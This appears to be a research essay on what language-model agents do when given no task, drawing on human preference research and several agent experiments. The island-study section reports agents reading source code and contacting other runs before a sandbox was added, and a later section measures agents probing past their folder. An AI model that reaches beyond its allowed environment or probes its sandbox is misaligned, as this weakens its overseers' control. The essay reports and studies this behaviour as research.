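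Experiments on people cast doubt on the assumption, made so far, that a preference exists before the choice and that the setup may hide or distort it. In his 1995 review article *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

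Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of these experiments in a Las Vegas casino. In a typical pair of bets, the safer one gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, players set a higher price on the riskier one about 88 per cent of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent set a higher price on the riskier one.

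Economists repeated such experiments with larger stakes and other safeguards, and the reversals persisted. They disappeared only in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The reversals occur partly because people price a bet in money, which draws their attention to the amounts they could win. When they choose between bets, they give more weight to the chance of winning.

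Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. In *The Construction of Preference*, a later collection with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people building preferences on the spot from "whatever cues are available", including misleading ones.

The constructive view fits language models quite well. A model computes each output from its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and its context, and has no obvious stored ranking of activities. The form of the answer may also matter. A terminal takes input as commands, which could lead a model to give more weight to activities that commands can carry out, much as people give more weight to money when asked for a price.

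The idea of a preference is still useful. As long as the weights stay the same, the same context gives the same probabilities, so the way the model constructs its choices is stable even when the choices vary. If an agent writes essays under many different arrangements, that regularity is worth knowing whether or not the preference existed before each choice. To find such regularities, experimenters need more than one method. For example, they could let an agent pick an activity at the start of one run, and in another run interrupt it halfway and offer a switch.

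When an agent's choices do vary, the reason matters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes three sources of variation in the human judgements that developers use to train models. Some people weigh legitimate considerations differently in different contexts, others have no underlying preference, and others respond to features that shouldn't matter, such as wording or order. An agent that writes an essay when it has a reader and a program when it has a user might be weighing a relevant difference. An agent that always picks the first activity on a list gives no evidence of a preference between the activities.

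People and agents differ in how long a constructed preference lasts. Simon et al. (2008) found that changes in people's preferences during a decision were gone a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. An agent's context and saved notes can prolong the effect of a decision until someone clears them, so testing whether the preference lasts without them requires a run with a fresh context and clean files.

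### Lhermitte's patients

Some people with brain damage use objects merely because the objects are in front of them. The French neurologist Lhermitte named this "utilization behaviour" in 1983 and linked it to damage in the frontal lobes. In his procedure, the examiner moved an everyday object, such as a glass, into the patient's view and then within reach. These patients took the object and used it, whereas a healthy person would probably ask what to do with it.

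Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone (2014) review this and later research in *Utilization Behavior*. They note that patients see no discrepancy between their actions and their intentions, and will say that they wanted to do what they did. Patients can also carry out elaborate tasks, such as taking measurements, fetching a hammer and hanging a picture. Someone may therefore sincerely say they intended an activity, and complete a long series of purposeful steps, without this showing that they would have chosen it in other surroundings.

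Sometimes a whole setting prompts behaviour. When Lhermitte described a private house as a museum, two patients began to examine the furniture and comment on the pictures. Doctors brought another patient, who had taught for a living, into a lecture room with a board and pens, and the patient started teaching them. The patient's past determined which behaviour the room prompted, much as a terminal prompts programming in a model that learned from records of programming.

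In the terms used for agents, the patients have a disposition to use whatever is within reach, and the particular object determines what they do by default. Drinking from a glass that someone has just held out is not evidence that a patient prefers to drink.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each has a parallel in a task-free run. One is that seeing an object triggers a familiar routine, which a damaged supervisory system fails to suppress. On this account, the behaviour is unlikely while the patient is absorbed in another task. Similarly, the agents studied by Engländer and colleagues had assigned tasks and mostly ignored the solutions planted in their environments. Another explanation is that patients can't represent their own goals, so they have nothing to compare the action with. An agent without a task also starts without a stated goal.

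Another explanation, a social one, is that patients may misjudge what the examiner wants. An agent may likewise treat a terminal and an empty folder as a sign that the operator wants software. Iaccarino and colleagues consider all these accounts of the patients' behavior incomplete.

Even in these patients, the method of testing affects how often utilization behaviour appears. In a study of 60 people with brain lesions, placing objects nearby without drawing attention to them produced no utilization behaviour. Lhermitte's method produced it in 3 of the 30 patients with frontal damage. Having patients describe everyday activities while objects suddenly appeared produced it in 12 of the 30.

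The comparison with agents has limits. The patients have lost a form of control that healthy adults have, and doctors can compare their behaviour with how they acted before the injury. An agent relies on its context without having been damaged, and it has no earlier, context-free behaviour for comparison. Similar behaviour also doesn't imply a similar mechanism. Still, the patients show that complex, purposeful behaviour can depend on whatever is within reach, even when the person claims to have intended it.

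### A working definition

A model has an autonomous preference for activity A over activity B if agents running it choose A more often than B both in setups that favour A and in setups that favour B. The agent must have the means to do either activity, have discovered both and be free to do neither. A claim of such a preference applies only to the model version and range of setups tested, and implies nothing about how training produced the preference.

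This definition is demanding because a preference has to outweigh the setup. In the earlier invented example, the model leaned slightly towards the essay, but a setup that added 2 to the utility of programming produced programs in 82 per cent of runs. If another setup adds 2 to the essay's utility instead, programs fall to 8 per cent of runs. The model therefore has no autonomous preference, because it usually does whichever activity the setup favours. If the essay's own utility were 3.5 instead of 1.0, the model would write the essay in most runs under both setups, 73 per cent in the first and 99 per cent in the second.

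The model can fail the test and still have a leaning. If it had none, the two setups would produce programs in 88 and 12 per cent of runs. The lower figures of 82 and 8 per cent reflect a slight leaning towards the essay. Detecting a leaning that small takes many runs and a formal criterion for choices that depend on framing.

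## What agents did without a task in different environments

Most task-free experiments can't establish an autonomous preference in this sense, because each used only one setup or a narrow range of them. But the environments differed widely between experiments. Some agents had only a memory store and a person to write to, others had a Linux computer with internet access, and one group had bodies on a simulated island.

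### A memory store and an operator

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, by the computer scientist Stefan Szeider, agents could save, search and delete notes and message a human operator, but they couldn't run code. The operator replied to messages but usually didn't start a conversation. After each response, the harness called the model again, and the response served as the agent's private note to itself. Szeider ran six models three times each, with ten of these cycles per run.

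Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project and worked on it over several cycles ("systematic production"). In four runs, the agent experimented on itself ("methodological self-inquiry"). One agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its own first action in the next cycle, got it wrong and designed a better test. In the other seven runs, the agent built philosophical theories about its own nature ("recursive conceptualization").

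OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were split between self-inquiry and philosophy, and xAI's Grok 4 showed each pattern once. If all six models had the same chance of each pattern, at least three would keep to a single pattern in all their runs only about 3 per cent of the time, so the choice of model probably affected the pattern.

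Szeider describes some models as deterministic, but three runs are too few to establish that. A model that follows a pattern in only 37 per cent of runs would still show it in all three about one time in twenty. The low temperatures (0 to 0.2) may also have hidden some variation.

The prompt made some activities more likely than others. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose what to explore, which discouraged doing nothing. Apart from tool instructions, the prompt described little except the agent's own situation: it exists in cycles, its memories persist and an operator hosts it. With no files to look through, the agent had more material about itself than about anything else. This may partly explain why 11 of the 18 runs were about the agent's own workings or nature.

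The operator's replies also influenced what some agents discussed. When a Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent can follow its own interests. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic. After the operator approved its definition and supplied examples, the agent began to compare itself to consciousness arising from neurons. An Opus agent moved from philosophical analogies to scientific theories after the operator challenged one of its arguments. Later it asked how their exchange could be won. The operator replied that the game wasn't infinite, "since I'm mortal", and the agent spent the end of the run discussing how limits create meaning.

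Szeider later repeated the 18 runs without the message channel. None of the repeat runs showed methodological self-inquiry, compared with four of the original runs. If the channel made no difference, all four would fall among the runs with the channel about 5 per cent of the time. This is moderate evidence that the pattern depended on having someone to talk to.

*What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026), a set of lecture slides from March, concludes that "whatever emerges comes from the model". This is mostly reasonable for differences between the models, since they all started with the same prompt and tools. But the shared setup could have caused what the models had in common, such as their frequent writing about themselves.

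Another experiment in the same lecture counts against the claim. Agents worked on an impossible job and rated how unpleasant it was on a seven-point scale. After they called a tool that supposedly restored their equilibrium, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although the tool only added text to the context. A tool that gave a neutral status report had little effect. An operator's reply also adds text to the context, so it could change what an agent writes about itself.

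### A conversation with a clock

In *Does AI Get Bored?* (September 2025), Tim Kellogg gave models even less to respond to. Kellogg told them they had ten hours and nothing to do, and could use the time however they wanted. After each message, the program replied only with the time remaining, such as "7 hours and 0 minutes to go", which it calculated from how much text the model had written.

Most commonly, models offered to help. They asked what the countdown was for and whether the user wanted a reminder, often in nearly identical messages. Some models focused on the countdown itself. DeepSeek R1 spent pages converting hours into minutes, Moonshot's Kimi K2 repeatedly drew clock faces, and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models programmed a countdown clock. Several models wrote poems, all of which mentioned time. The time was the only new information the models received each turn, so these activities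 are poor evidence of a particular interest in clocks.

GPT-5 depended less on the countdown. In one conversation it followed its own plan, inventing a programming language, writing a five-part story and practising memory exercises. Kellogg also gave some models tools for drawing, searching the web or pretending to travel in time, but the models often ignored them. When they did search the web, they were generally looking for something for the user. The summary of these results, which Kellogg calls "frail", describes typical behaviour without giving rates.

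Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, also discussed the format of its conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model covers its open-ended interactions with itself. According to *Section 7*, an outside summary of that part of the card, 55 per cent of these conversations ended in circular discussion of being unable to conclude. If the harness kept prompting for another reply, as Kellogg's did, the model was discussing a difficulty that the setup had created.

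### Files and a code runner

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, tools for reading, writing and listing files, and a harness that ran the code it wrote. When the user supplied no task, the harness prompted the agent to propose one. Over several runs, the agent made a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, and programs that checked for leap years, palindromes and prime numbers.

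Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to common tasks in the training data. The setup also favoured them, because the agent acted by writing code and worked in the folder that held its own program. The instruction to propose a task ruled out leaving the computer alone. So the study can't separate a habit of writing beginner's exercises from the effect of a setup built around code.

The agent explored its files only when the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often reread the same ones. Ye and colleagues found that the same model explored little even when told to.

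Poor notes also caused repetition. Sometimes the agent saved a result without recording the task, then set itself the same task in the next run. An observer could mistake the repetition for a strong preference. The agent's tasks were most varied when the prompt encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together.

### A Linux computer and other agents

The AI Village is a public project in which several agents run side by side for months. Each agent has a Linux computer, full internet access, a Google workspace and a shared group chat, according to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

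*Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* (Binksmith) describes a season in which seven agents chose which computer games to play. They did have an assigned goal, to complete as many games as possible in a week, but they completed none. GPT-5 kept playing Minesweeper, while Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent most of their time on 2048, a number puzzle that needs only four keys. Binksmith describes no programming, so agents with a Linux computer don't always program when the prompt names another activity.

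The o3 agent spent almost the whole week on spreadsheets, mainly looking for one that probably didn't exist. Its memory contained old to-do items about that spreadsheet. When the organisers reminded it of the goal, it played 2048 for one session, then went back to its search. Binksmith notes that o3 had also drifted towards spreadsheets during earlier goals, so the behaviour could reflect a tendency of the model as well as its old notes. Running o3 with a cleared memory would help to separate these two causes.

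In other weeks the organisers let the agents choose their own goals, but the opening messages still influenced their choices. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the organisers ruled out documents and spreadsheets because the agents had been making so many. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then programmed generative art, and o3 worked on a bot to fetch NASA's astronomy pictures.

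AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) covers a week in December when Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to correspond with people about philosophy, while DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard. The opening message had mentioned emails from people who wanted to get in touch and suggested that the agents clear their inboxes, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 set out to do so. The emails made it easy for the agents to correspond with people, which an agent on an isolated computer couldn't have done.

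In February 2026, newer models again chose their own goals, after a message urging them "not to sleep, wait, or monitor". AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that they built many archives, dashboards and other software projects, often about the Village itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead wrote 52 essays on subjects such as how agents coordinate, and saved them with the same version-control tools that the others used for code. AI Digest also reports that during an earlier break between goals, agents with computers wrote a shared cosmic story that reached its 154th sentence.

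These weeks show that agents with computers sometimes choose writing over programming. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because the agents influenced one another and carried memories from earlier goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summaries used here for the October, December and February weeks, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors.

### A body on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave each coding agent a body to control on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent sent commands from a terminal and received text descriptions of its surroundings. The first message was "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, the harness prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

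In the main experiment, thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code each spent 30 hours on the island. They climbed hills, stacked cubes, arranged them into pictures and invented sports, such as rolling the rock at cubes set up as bowling pins. Every hour, the harness reset the island and cleared the agents' context but kept their files.

The agents' histories diverged even though they all started with the same model and setup. One agent drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its notes each time for shapes it had already made. It was also the only agent that never recorded the jumping technique needed to reach the raised platforms, and it never stood on one. Its activities were therefore limited partly by what it had not discovered.

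The agents still wrote programs, and used them to do things on the island, such as arranging blocks into a Christmas tree. The study doesn't measure how much time the agents spent programming, because the researchers labeled scripts that moved blocks as building or drawing.

The main setup included a file that described the agent as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues removed this file and shortened the system prompt for five further runs, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is fairly good evidence that the agents didn't need the description to stay active, though those runs still included the memory files and the messages asking the agent to continue. Without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

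Five agents running GPT-5.5 in Codex and five running Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code engaged in a much narrower range of activities. The Codex agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files. As in Ou's comparison of Claude and Codex, both the model and the harness changed, so either could have caused the difference.

In early runs without a sandbox, some agents read the island's source code or found other runs and interacted with them. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote reflective notes about what it was testing. The researchers added a sandbox to prevent this. These runs suggest that access to a few extra folders can change what an agent focuses on, as well as the tools it has.

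### Medium and theme

Agents without a terminal wrote more reflection and theory, while those with a code runner and little else made software. Some themes appeared in both kinds of environment. One of Szeider's o3 agents, which couldn't run code, designed an algorithm based on ant colonies, wrote a Python script to test it, and found four bugs by tracing the script's behaviour in text. An Opus agent in the same study drew on the idea of Conway's Game of Life to ask whether its own intentions might emerge from simple patterns, while Ou's Claude agents, which had a terminal, built the game.

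These cases suggest that the environment determines an agent's medium more than its theme. An agent interested in emergence might write philosophy when it has only a notebook and a simulation when it has a computer. But the evidence is thin. Emergence also came up in the o3 agent's work on ants and in the Gemini agent's conversations with the operator, so it may be a common subject for language models rather than a particular interest of Claude's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also programmed the Game of Life in the AI Village, but it did so to test a way of pasting code into an editor.

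Three models that appear in several of these studies allow a somewhat better comparison.

| Environment | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and an operator (*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*) | Projects in all three runs | Projects in all three runs | Philosophy in all three runs |
| A countdown (Kellogg) | A programming language, stories and memory exercises | Not tested | Repeated questions about the user's needs; drawings of clocks |
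| A Linux computer in October 2025 (AI Digest) | An archive of AI research papers | A bot for astronomy pictures | Research on online courses, a document on AI governance and a timeline of AI |

GPT-5 and o3 tended to start projects wherever they were, which fits the idea that an agent's disposition stays the same and the environment changes only the medium. That idea is too simple for Opus 4.1. Its philosophical theme disappeared in the Village, and in Kellogg's trial Opus models tended to open with profound remarks but soon began repeating themselves.

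### Why these comparisons can't separate the causes

Even in this comparison, the studies differed in much more than their environments. Szeider asked for exploration in the prompt, Kellogg's program repeatedly sent the agent the time, and the Village organisers asked for a goal that didn't involve documents or spreadsheets. The table below shows what else differed between four of the studies.

| Study | Models | Main tools | Instruction | Length |
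|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* | Six large commercial models | Notes and messages | Explore freely | 10 cycles |
| Nachkov and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Files and a code runner | Propose a task and solve it | Several runs |
| Kellogg | Many large and small models | None, or drawing, search and pretend time travel | Use ten hours however you want | A set amount of text |
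| Cloos and colleagues | Mainly Claude Opus 4.7 | A terminal and a simulated body | Continue doing whatever you want | Mostly 30 hours |

In the earlier two-option example, the chance of programming depended on p − w + s, where p − w is the model's own leaning towards programming over writing and s is what the setup adds. Both parts can differ between studies, but the results show only the total difference. A total difference of 3 could come entirely from the setup, or the second setup could add 5 more than the first while the second model's own leaning is 2 lower. More studies don't help if each uses its own models and its own setup.

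The researchers also recorded activities differently. Szeider classified whole runs by their approach, Cloos and colleagues used a model to label stretches of at least five minutes, and Nachkov and colleagues described examples. So an agent that wrote a program about its own memory could count as a project in one study and as file maintenance in another.

Comparisons within a study are more informative. Szeider had each of the six models rate all 18 histories on a ten-point scale of how much experience the agent had. The ratings depended about as much on the history in the context as on the model reading it, though they aren't reliable evidence of experience. The average rating each model gave ranged from 1.6 for GPT-5 to 6.9 for Sonnet, while the average rating each model's histories received ranged from 2.5 for o3's to 7.1 for Sonnet's.

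The design of *Read and Ignore* (2026) works because every model read every history. An experimenter could measure the environment's effect on activity in the same way, by running the same models with the same prompts and tools and changing only what the agents find.

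## A comparison that changed only the files

For *Read and Ignore*, Diana Kozachek and Kinjalk Srivastava ran nearly this experiment. They placed ten models in two kinds of workspace, an almost empty sandbox and one containing public-service records, and kept the harness, the prompts and the seven available actions the same. A large and consistent difference in what a model did between the two would therefore probably come from the files.

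### The workspaces and prompts

Besides the orientation files that introduce a workspace, the sandbox held two files, and each of the four workspaces with records held nine to eleven. The four covered governance, healthcare, education and environmental work. Their records were invented but modelled on how real services operate, and they included decisions for the agent to resolve, with correct answers that the researchers could check against the files.

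Every workspace was a static file tree that only the agent changed. No emails arrived during a run, and no other outside event prompted the agent to act. This makes actions much easier to attribute than in the AI Village, where agents reacted to emails and to one another. But an agent that mostly responds to events will look more passive here than it would in a busy office.

Each model worked under four prompts. One asked for a summary, and the other three were open-ended. One of the open-ended prompts read "Do what you want." and another told the agent that it had no task. Each combination of model, prompt and workspace had 15 runs, which made 2,400 runs with records (10 × 4 × 4 × 15). The sandbox had 25 runs for each combination of model and prompt, or 1,000 in total.

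Kozachek and Srivastava compared up to 50 turns per run, where a turn is one output from the model and the action that follows. They used fixed rules to sort the turns into nine types, such as exploring files, writing a file or reflecting on the situation. A run counted as productive if the agent made a file or set itself a task. Even an empty file counted, so this is a poor measure of quality.

### Reading without acting

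Under the open-ended prompts, agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs but were productive in only 18.7 per cent. With an explicit task, they were productive in 86.0 per cent. Most of the models could evidently do some work in these folders but rarely started any without a task.

Unproductive runs could look very different. In the environmental workspace, when told "Do what you want.", Claude Sonnet 4 read every file once, said its understanding was complete, and finished at turn 9. Mistral-Small-2603 repeated the same actions for all 50 turns, and on turn 50 it was rereading the README it had opened on turn 1.

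A hint was not enough to get most of the models working. In an additional set of runs, Kozachek and Srivastava used the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." GLM-4.5-Air named at least one of the decisions in every run, and GPT-4.1-mini did so in 87 per cent of runs, but neither worked on any. Both models usually noticed something that needed doing, so a failure to find work doesn't fully explain their inactivity. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4 in these runs, worked on at least one decision in 87 per cent of them.

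The agents that Engländer and colleagues studied also ignored useful files, even though they had assigned tasks. They used planted solutions most often when the prompt explicitly required them to investigate every file they discovered before continuing.

### Opposite effects on different models

In the sandbox, agents were productive in 16.0 per cent of open-ended runs, compared with 18.7 per cent when they had records. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.11), but the records may still have had an overall effect, since a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from a fall of half a percentage point to a rise of about six points.

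The average also conceals large changes for individual models. The table gives the percentage of open-ended runs that were productive.

| Model | Sandbox | Records | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7 | 32.2 | +21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 18.3 | +18.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.0 | 4.4 | +4.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.0 | 2.2 | +2.2 |
| Mistral-Small-2603 | 1.3 | 3.3 | +2.0 |
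| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Apertus-8B | 98.7 | 90.0 | −8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3 | 33.9 | −15.4 |

One plausible explanation is that the models were doing different kinds of work. Claude Sonnet 4 typically read the records and wrote one summary of them, which it could hardly do in an empty folder. Meta's Llama and Apertus, a public Swiss model, often wrote boilerplate, which doesn't require records. These two may have spent more of their turns reading when there was more to read.

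These results don't fit the assumption in the earlier two-option example that the setup adds the same amount, s, to an activity's utility for every model. If the two options are producing something and producing nothing, the change in utility is the change in ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the chance of producing something. The records added about 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, and subtracted about 0.6 for Llama and about 2.1 for Apertus. The effect was larger for Apertus than for Llama even though its percentage fell by less, because changing a rate close to 100 per cent takes a large change in utility. The Apertus figure is imprecise because only one of its 75 sandbox runs was unproductive.

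The subject of the records made little difference to overall production, which ranged from 17.6 per cent in healthcare to 20.4 per cent in environmental work. Records did help agents that had an explicit task. With records, they completed it in 83.7 per cent of runs, compared with 64.8 per cent in the sandbox, and needed an average of 16.1 turns instead of 25.7.

### A permutation test

A model's rate would usually differ a little between two sets of runs even if the files had no effect. Kozachek and Srivastava used a permutation test to find out how much of the change could be due to chance.

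Each model had 75 open-ended runs in the sandbox and 180 with records. If the files made no difference, the labels "sandbox" and "records" would be arbitrary. To see what chance alone would produce, the researchers shuffled the labels among each model's 255 runs, recalculated the ten changes and averaged their sizes, ignoring direction so that rises and falls wouldn't cancel out. They repeated this 10,000 times.

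The real average change was 7.5 points, while 95 per cent of the shuffles gave an average of 3.6 points or less. The p-value, the probability of a change at least as large as the real one if the labels were arbitrary, was 0.0001.

That is about the lowest value that 10,000 shuffles can give. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend the formula

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

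where m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that gave a result at least as extreme as the real one. Even if no shuffle does, p is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. The formula never gives zero because a random selection of shuffles can't rule out that some other arrangement would match the real result.

The test gives strong evidence that the two sets of runs differed, but it can't show why. If a company had changed how it served a model between the two sets, that would also show up as a difference.

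### Which rankings carried over

The models ranked in much the same order of productivity in both environments, with a Spearman correlation of 0.79. Apertus, Llama and Claude Sonnet 4 came first, second and third in both.

Those three models account for most of the agreement. Six of the other seven were never productive in the sandbox, so they tied for last place there. For those seven models alone, the correlation recalculated from the table is only about 0.2. A run in an empty folder can identify the models that produce a lot, but it can't predict which of the inactive ones will start working when they have records. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, was productive in none of its 75 sandbox runs but in almost one in five runs with records.

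The models' ranking by how often they read files barely carried over, with a correlation of 0.19. Kozachek and Srivastava point out that the sandbox measure depends on just two files. There is also a ceiling effect, because agents read the records in nearly every run and small differences near 100 per cent can determine the models' order. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence that a tendency to read depends on the environment.

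### Looking outside the folder

The clearest overall change was in boundary probing, in which an agent tests the limits of its environment. It fell from 0.87 turns per run in the sandbox to 0.34 with records. Most of the probing was mundane, such as listing the parent folder or trying to import blocked software. An agent that finds almost nothing in its own folder has an obvious reason to look in the one above, so more probing doesn't necessarily mean the agent wants to escape.

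Agents with records reread files in 17.7 turns per run, compared with 13.9 for agents without records, and reflected on their situation in 2.91, compared with 1.97. The extra material therefore gave them more to read and think about without clearly making them more productive.

The size of the fall in probing is uncertain. The largest change for any one model was 2.23 turns per run, about two fifths of the total fall across the ten models. Rewording a prompt could have a larger effect. In a sandbox test of two models, one model's probing fell from between 2.7 and 3.7 turns per run to 0.1 or less when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning.

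### Reworded prompts and repeated runs

Kozachek and Srivastava tested the effect of wording with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B in all four record workspaces. They replaced "Do what you want." with "Do whatever you would like to do." or "It is entirely up to you what you do." They replaced the prompt without a goal with "No task has been assigned to you." or "There is currently no task for you to complete." They ran each combination of model, wording and workspace ten times.

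The type of outcome was stable within each model. Llama produced boilerplate in all 16 combinations of wording and workspace, and none of its files contradicted the records. Qwen never produced boilerplate, and the files it did write were based on the records.

How often the models produced something varied much more. Llama's rate ranged from 30 to 100 per cent and averaged 76 per cent over the 16 combinations, compared with 34 per cent under the original open-ended prompts. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the original one includes a third prompt that the researchers didn't reword, but the gap is far larger than the 15-point change that came with the records.

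Wording can also affect comparisons between models that have tasks. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that giving models tools could make these comparisons more sensitive to prompt wording, and recommends reporting results for several wordings.

Some of the apparent effect of wording may be variation between sets of runs. Kozachek and Srivastava repeated the "Do what you want." runs in the governance workspace with the same wording and 15 random seeds. Llama's production rose from 53 to 100 per cent, and Apertus's from 73 to 100 per cent. Two reworded versions of the prompt had given 80 and 100 per cent for Llama in that workspace, but the new wording may have had little to do with the increase over the original 53 per cent.

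If Llama's underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap this large between two sets of 15 runs would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. It was the largest gap among ten models, which makes it less surprising, but something about how the model ran may have changed. The permutation test doesn't allow for changes between sets of runs, so the falls for Llama and Apertus in the main comparison are less certain than that test alone suggests.

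Other results changed less in the repeat. Nine of the ten models kept their most frequent type of outcome, although for seven of them this was inactivity. The production ranking correlated at 0.85 with the original. By that standard, the correlation of 0.79 between the sandbox and the records is high, since rerunning one prompt in one workspace changed the order almost as much as moving between the sandbox and the records did. The repeat wasn't an exact copy, because it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of Sonnet 4 and accessed Gemini through a different service.

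### Agents that wanted an instruction

In 32.4 per cent of open-ended runs, the agent said that it needed an instruction. None of the seven actions let it address a user, so if it then waited, the researchers recorded inaction. If it had left a question in a file, they would have counted that as producing an artifact. The setup therefore had no way to record either as a request for a task.

An agent may leave the folder unchanged because it has finished looking around, is stuck in a loop, or is waiting for someone to assign work. Only the first is much like choosing to do nothing, so an unproductive run doesn't necessarily show that the agent made that choice. Giving the agent a way to ask questions would help observers distinguish these cases.

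The 32.4 per cent figure shouldn't be treated as a general rate, because it also depends on the prompt's wording. In the education workspace, Qwen2.5-7B replied that it needed an instruction in 60 per cent of runs with the prompt "Do what you want." The rate was 0 per cent with one rewording of that prompt and 100 per cent with the other.

The harness may matter as well. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on tasks with unclear or missing information. On average, agents asked for clarification in 26.6 per cent of these runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three. The standard deviation was 7.4 points across harnesses, mostly because of NullClaw, and 3.9 across models.

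Nobody answered the agents' questions in that study either. When the goal was missing, agents succeeded in 12.5 per cent of runs. Huang and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 36.6 per cent if agents that asked questions had succeeded as often as agents with full instructions. An agent that stops to ask may therefore be capable of doing the work.

When an agent has no task, asking for one can also be the right response. Kozachek and Srivastava report that their university used the test to choose an assistant for admissions advice. The university selected Mistral-Small-2603, one of the least productive models, because none of the files it wrote was boilerplate or contradicted the records. Without a task, this model tended to reply that it needed an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 was more productive, but 13.3 per cent of its open-ended runs ended with a file that contradicted the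 records.

### Older models and unchanged tools

The results may not apply to the strongest current models. Four of the ten models are small, with about 7 to 12 billion weights, and most of the others are older or lightweight versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's work on the decisions in the records suggests that newer models may take more initiative.

Google's Gemma 3 12B produced nothing in the sandbox, but this may reflect a problem with the format, because the harness couldn't read 54.7 per cent of its turns as valid actions. With records, Gemma made almost no invalid actions and still produced nothing. Excluding Gemma didn't change the main findings. Excluding Apertus as well widened the gap in production, to 12.1 per cent with records against 7.7 per cent without, so the overall average depends on which models the researchers chose.

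Researchers can no longer repeat the Claude runs exactly on Anthropic's own platforms. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4 was retired on 15 June 2026 and Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. The company acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to them for comparative studies. Cost is less of an obstacle, since all 2,400 runs with records cost about $120 in total.

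The comparison also changed two things about the files at once. The record workspaces had more files than the sandbox, and those files had a definite subject. A control folder with nine to eleven unrelated files would help show whether the agents responded to the subject or just to having more to read.

The experiment's main limitation in explaining why agents so often program is that both environments were file trees with the same tools. It tests the effect of the files' content, and can't show what an agent would do with a canvas or a musical keyboard instead of files and commands. The production rate also counts programs and essays alike, so an agent could switch from one to the other without changing it.

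## Designing an environment in which programming is optional

To find out whether an agent programs because of its tools, an experimenter has to offer it tools for other activities. The ideal is a null environment, which favours no activity and gives the agent real alternatives to programming, including doing nothing. No actual environment is completely neutral, but an experimenter can remove many biases and check for the rest.

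There are three main ways to approach this ideal. An empty environment offers very few options, a balanced environment makes several options about equally easy, and a varied set includes several environments with different biases.

### Empty environments

Even an empty environment with few cues may not be neutral, because agents may use the few options left in it more than they would elsewhere. A psychology experiment reported in *Just think* (2014) illustrates this. Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone for 15 minutes in a bare room, where they could think or press a button that gave them an electric shock. The main results cover 42 people who had already felt the shock and said they would pay to avoid another. Of these, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once.

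Wilson and colleagues concluded that most people would rather do something unpleasant than do nothing. Fox, Thompson and colleagues disagreed in *Is thinking really aversive?* (2014), pointing out that 57 per cent of the participants never pressed the button and only 17 per cent pressed it more than twice. Of the 18 who pressed it, 14 gave curiosity or interest as a reason and 4 mentioned boredom. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues replied in *Would you fund this movie?* (2014) that participants hadn't much enjoyed thinking, which had surprised the researchers themselves.

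Later evidence favours curiosity over escape from one's thoughts as the reason people shock themselves. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, gave 34 people a choice of buttons, one of which produced no shock. If people pressed only to escape their thoughts, the harmless button would have been enough, but 88.2 per cent still shocked themselves. None of these experiments put the shock button in a room with books or music, so they can't show how much the bare room increased its use.

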